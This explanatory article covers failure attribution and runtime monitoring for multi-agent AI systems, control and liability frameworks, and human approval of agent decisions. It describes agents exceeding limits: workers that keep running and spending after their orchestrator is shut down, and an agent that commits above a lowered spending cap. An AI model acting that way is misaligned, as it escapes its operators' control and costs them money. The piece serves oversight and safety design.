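A complete record can be too long for people to read, as METR's investigators found in July. Researchers are therefore testing whether software can find the cause of a failure. They usually look for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is how often a method picks the exact step. Agent accuracy is how often the step it picks belongs to the right agent, which is easier to get right because one agent may take many steps.

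Who&When, a widely used test set, contains 184 failed runs, 58 from a system called Magentic-One and 126 from one called CaptainAgent, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a language model screening the records directly identified the agent at fault in 53% of the Magentic-One runs and the step at fault in 19%. On the CaptainAgent runs, the figures were 42% and 29%. A company that changed whichever agent the model identified would often change the wrong one.

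Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because it is hard to tell an agent that introduces an error from one that only repeats it. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Tracing the answer to its source would lead to the program, even though its result was correct.

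The BLADE method first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then examines how an agent used up to two of those sources, for example whether it misread one, treated a guess as a fact, passed on an existing error or repaired it. Finally, a model reads the whole record along with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which can be one the earlier checks didn't flag.

On 1,228 failed runs, BLADE found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the whole record, depending on the test set. Tracking which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but checking how agents used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets where Guo and colleagues tested it. They used a different model from the one behind the Who&When figures above, so these gains can't simply be added to those figures. Even if they could, an 11-point gain on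 29% would still leave a method wrong more than half the time.

Many of these test runs contain errors that researchers planted. *ReCast* (2026) describes a much larger collection, Who&When Pro, of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators put an error into each run that had succeeded and kept the new version only if it failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Another collection, TraceElephant, stores what each agent had in its context at every step, the kind of record a company would need for its own investigations.

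Some failures have no decisive step. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, for example, the payments were each permitted but together broke the cap. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the group. Even when one step was decisive, the agent that took it may not be what needs fixing. If a worker misread an ambiguous brief, the company should probably change how it writes briefs.

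### Warnings while the job is running

An explanation after a failure comes too late to stop a payment. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed, so it doesn't test whether software can warn of a failure in time without raising too many false alarms.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to read a job one step at a time and either let it continue or raise an alarm that identifies a step and an agent. Part of the training used pairs of records that were identical except that one also included the decisive error, so the model had to learn to change its verdict at that step. The researchers collected about 2,300 runs in mathematics, programming and open-ended tasks, and kept 15% for testing.

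AgentForesight found the exact step where the run went wrong in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general model in the comparison, found the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of sound ones. At these rates, if a company runs 1,000 jobs a day and 50 go wrong, AgentForesight would catch about 30 at the exact step and interrupt 23 sound jobs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would catch 27 and interrupt about 410.

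Real jobs would probably cause more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as sound only if it had no invalid tool calls and every step fitted its goal, but many real jobs succeed after an agent corrects a mistake. AgentForesight also did worse on open-ended tasks, where its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 48.7 out of 100, compared with 77.4 in mathematics and 78.9 in programming.

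On Who&When, AgentForesight's step accuracy was 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 37.2%, but the gap is weaker evidence for AgentForesight than it appears. The simplest fractions that give these figures are 15/26 and 16/43, so the two models were apparently scored on different numbers of runs. If the scores cover only runs in which a model raised an alarm, AgentForesight's alarms were more accurate, but it may not have found more failures.

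An alarm can also come late. In one of the paper's examples, a search agent returned the wrong town at step 3. AgentForesight identified the right agent but placed the error at step 5, Gemini 3 Flash attributed the error to a manager's plan at step 2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised no alarm. AgentForesight could therefore be a useful extra check, but the system would still need a spending cap for the failures it misses.

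### Who has the power to step in

Whoever receives an alarm also needs the power to stop the agents involved. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute built their August 2026 framework for the Australian government around the question of who has that power. For each failure, they identify who can apply a safeguard, depending on whether the agents share an owner, a set of agreed rules or neither.

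A single organisation that controls every agent can apply most safeguards itself. For example, if someone shuts down an orchestrator that has started ten workers, the workers may keep running and spending money with nobody in charge of them. The organisation can have its software pass every shutdown order on to the workers, and give each worker an expiry time in case the order doesn't arrive.

In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, set in a marketplace with agreed rules, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. After the deal, the company can't cancel on its own, and only the marketplace can provide a cooling-off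 period for everyone.

Open environments have no such authority. A business might check an unknown agent's reputation score before dealing with it, but in a Sybil attack, one agent registers many identities that recommend one another. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Running many agents isn't an attack in itself, but a reputation score that counted one person's agents as independent sources would be badly misleading.

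An identity system that links each agent to a verified person or organisation would help, but no single business can create one for the whole internet. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could organise it with government funding, and report that none has done so. In the meantime, a business can refuse to deal with unknown agents or limit how much it risks on them.

A company may also control less of a system than it thinks. When a customer sends an agent to ask a company's customer-service system for a refund, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. The framework can be used to find such gaps, but it lists safeguards without prescribing any, and it doesn't measure how well they work together.

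### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a repair firm's agent is ordering a part for a tenant's boiler. The parts supplier's agent gives it an out-of-date list of the boilers the part fits. The repair firm's agent also misreads the boiler's model number, because of a known weakness in the language model it runs on. The firm does not check orders before placing them, and its technician fits the wrong part, which floods the flat. The model's maker, the repair firm and the supplier have all contributed to the damage.

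No general rule sets each company's share of the blame. Courts apply ordinary law on contracts, negligence and defective products, which differs between countries. The repair firm is usually the easiest to hold responsible, because it chose to use the agent and did the work.

A firm is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible when the chatbot on its website gave a customer false information about discounted fares, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was partly at fault.

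The repair firm can then try to recover money from the other two companies. Its contract with the model's maker may limit what it can claim. A claim against the supplier could depend on records from both firms' agents, which is one reason Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Each company would sign the record of its own agents' actions, which would commit it to that account but wouldn't prove the account true.

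In the European Union, the tenant will soon have another option under the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who are injured by a defective product, or whose belongings are damaged by one, can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive doesn't cover a business's lost profits, so it wouldn't help a shop whose agents had wasted its advertising budget.

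### Binding duties and official advice

The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't provide compensation for victims. Its main duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, so they generally wouldn't cover agents that order boiler parts or book halls.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logs and ways for people to override or stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act mentions the danger of relying too much on automated output, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

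None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build on their models.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit agents' powers in advance and to keep people accountable for what the agents do. Reid and colleagues draw on it to recommend that agents have their own identities in a company's access system rather than borrow an employee's login. The US standards agency, NIST, began a programme on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

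Reid and colleagues' report is also advice. They note that the AIUC-1 standard makes logging mandatory, but it binds only organisations that choose to follow it. Advice can still have legal effects, because a court deciding whether a firm was careless may consider the official guidance at the time.

### Should a person approve every decision?

Having a person approve each decision has several benefits. An agent can't lose its job or pay damages, so it helps to involve someone who can. That person may also know something that isn't in any agent's context, such as the two sets of order numbers at the raincoat shop. Waiting for approval slows the system down, which leaves time to notice an error before it passes through ten agents. People who stop making decisions may also lose the skill to judge them, which is partly why Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people.

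A reviewer who had to approve 2,000 actions an hour, however, would soon approve them without properly checking. This could even increase the risk, if other people check less carefully because they think the reviewer has already checked. An attentive reviewer can also make a bad decision. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff looked into the agents' message board and advised that the test did not need to stop.

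Some courts already consider how a decision was made in practice, not just who formally approved it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a person's credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender officially decides whether to lend.

A company can test whether its approvals have become a formality. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and comparing how many reviewers catch under their normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. If reviewers find 18 out of 20 with plenty of time but only 8 under their normal load, most bad requests are getting through. The company then needs to send reviewers fewer requests or slow the agents down.

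Having people approve every decision makes sense when the decisions are few and serious, such as releasing the raincoat shop's remaining $6,000 or launching the tool library's application. When agents make thousands of small decisions, people can do more good by setting limits, checking a sample of the decisions and deciding when to stop the system.
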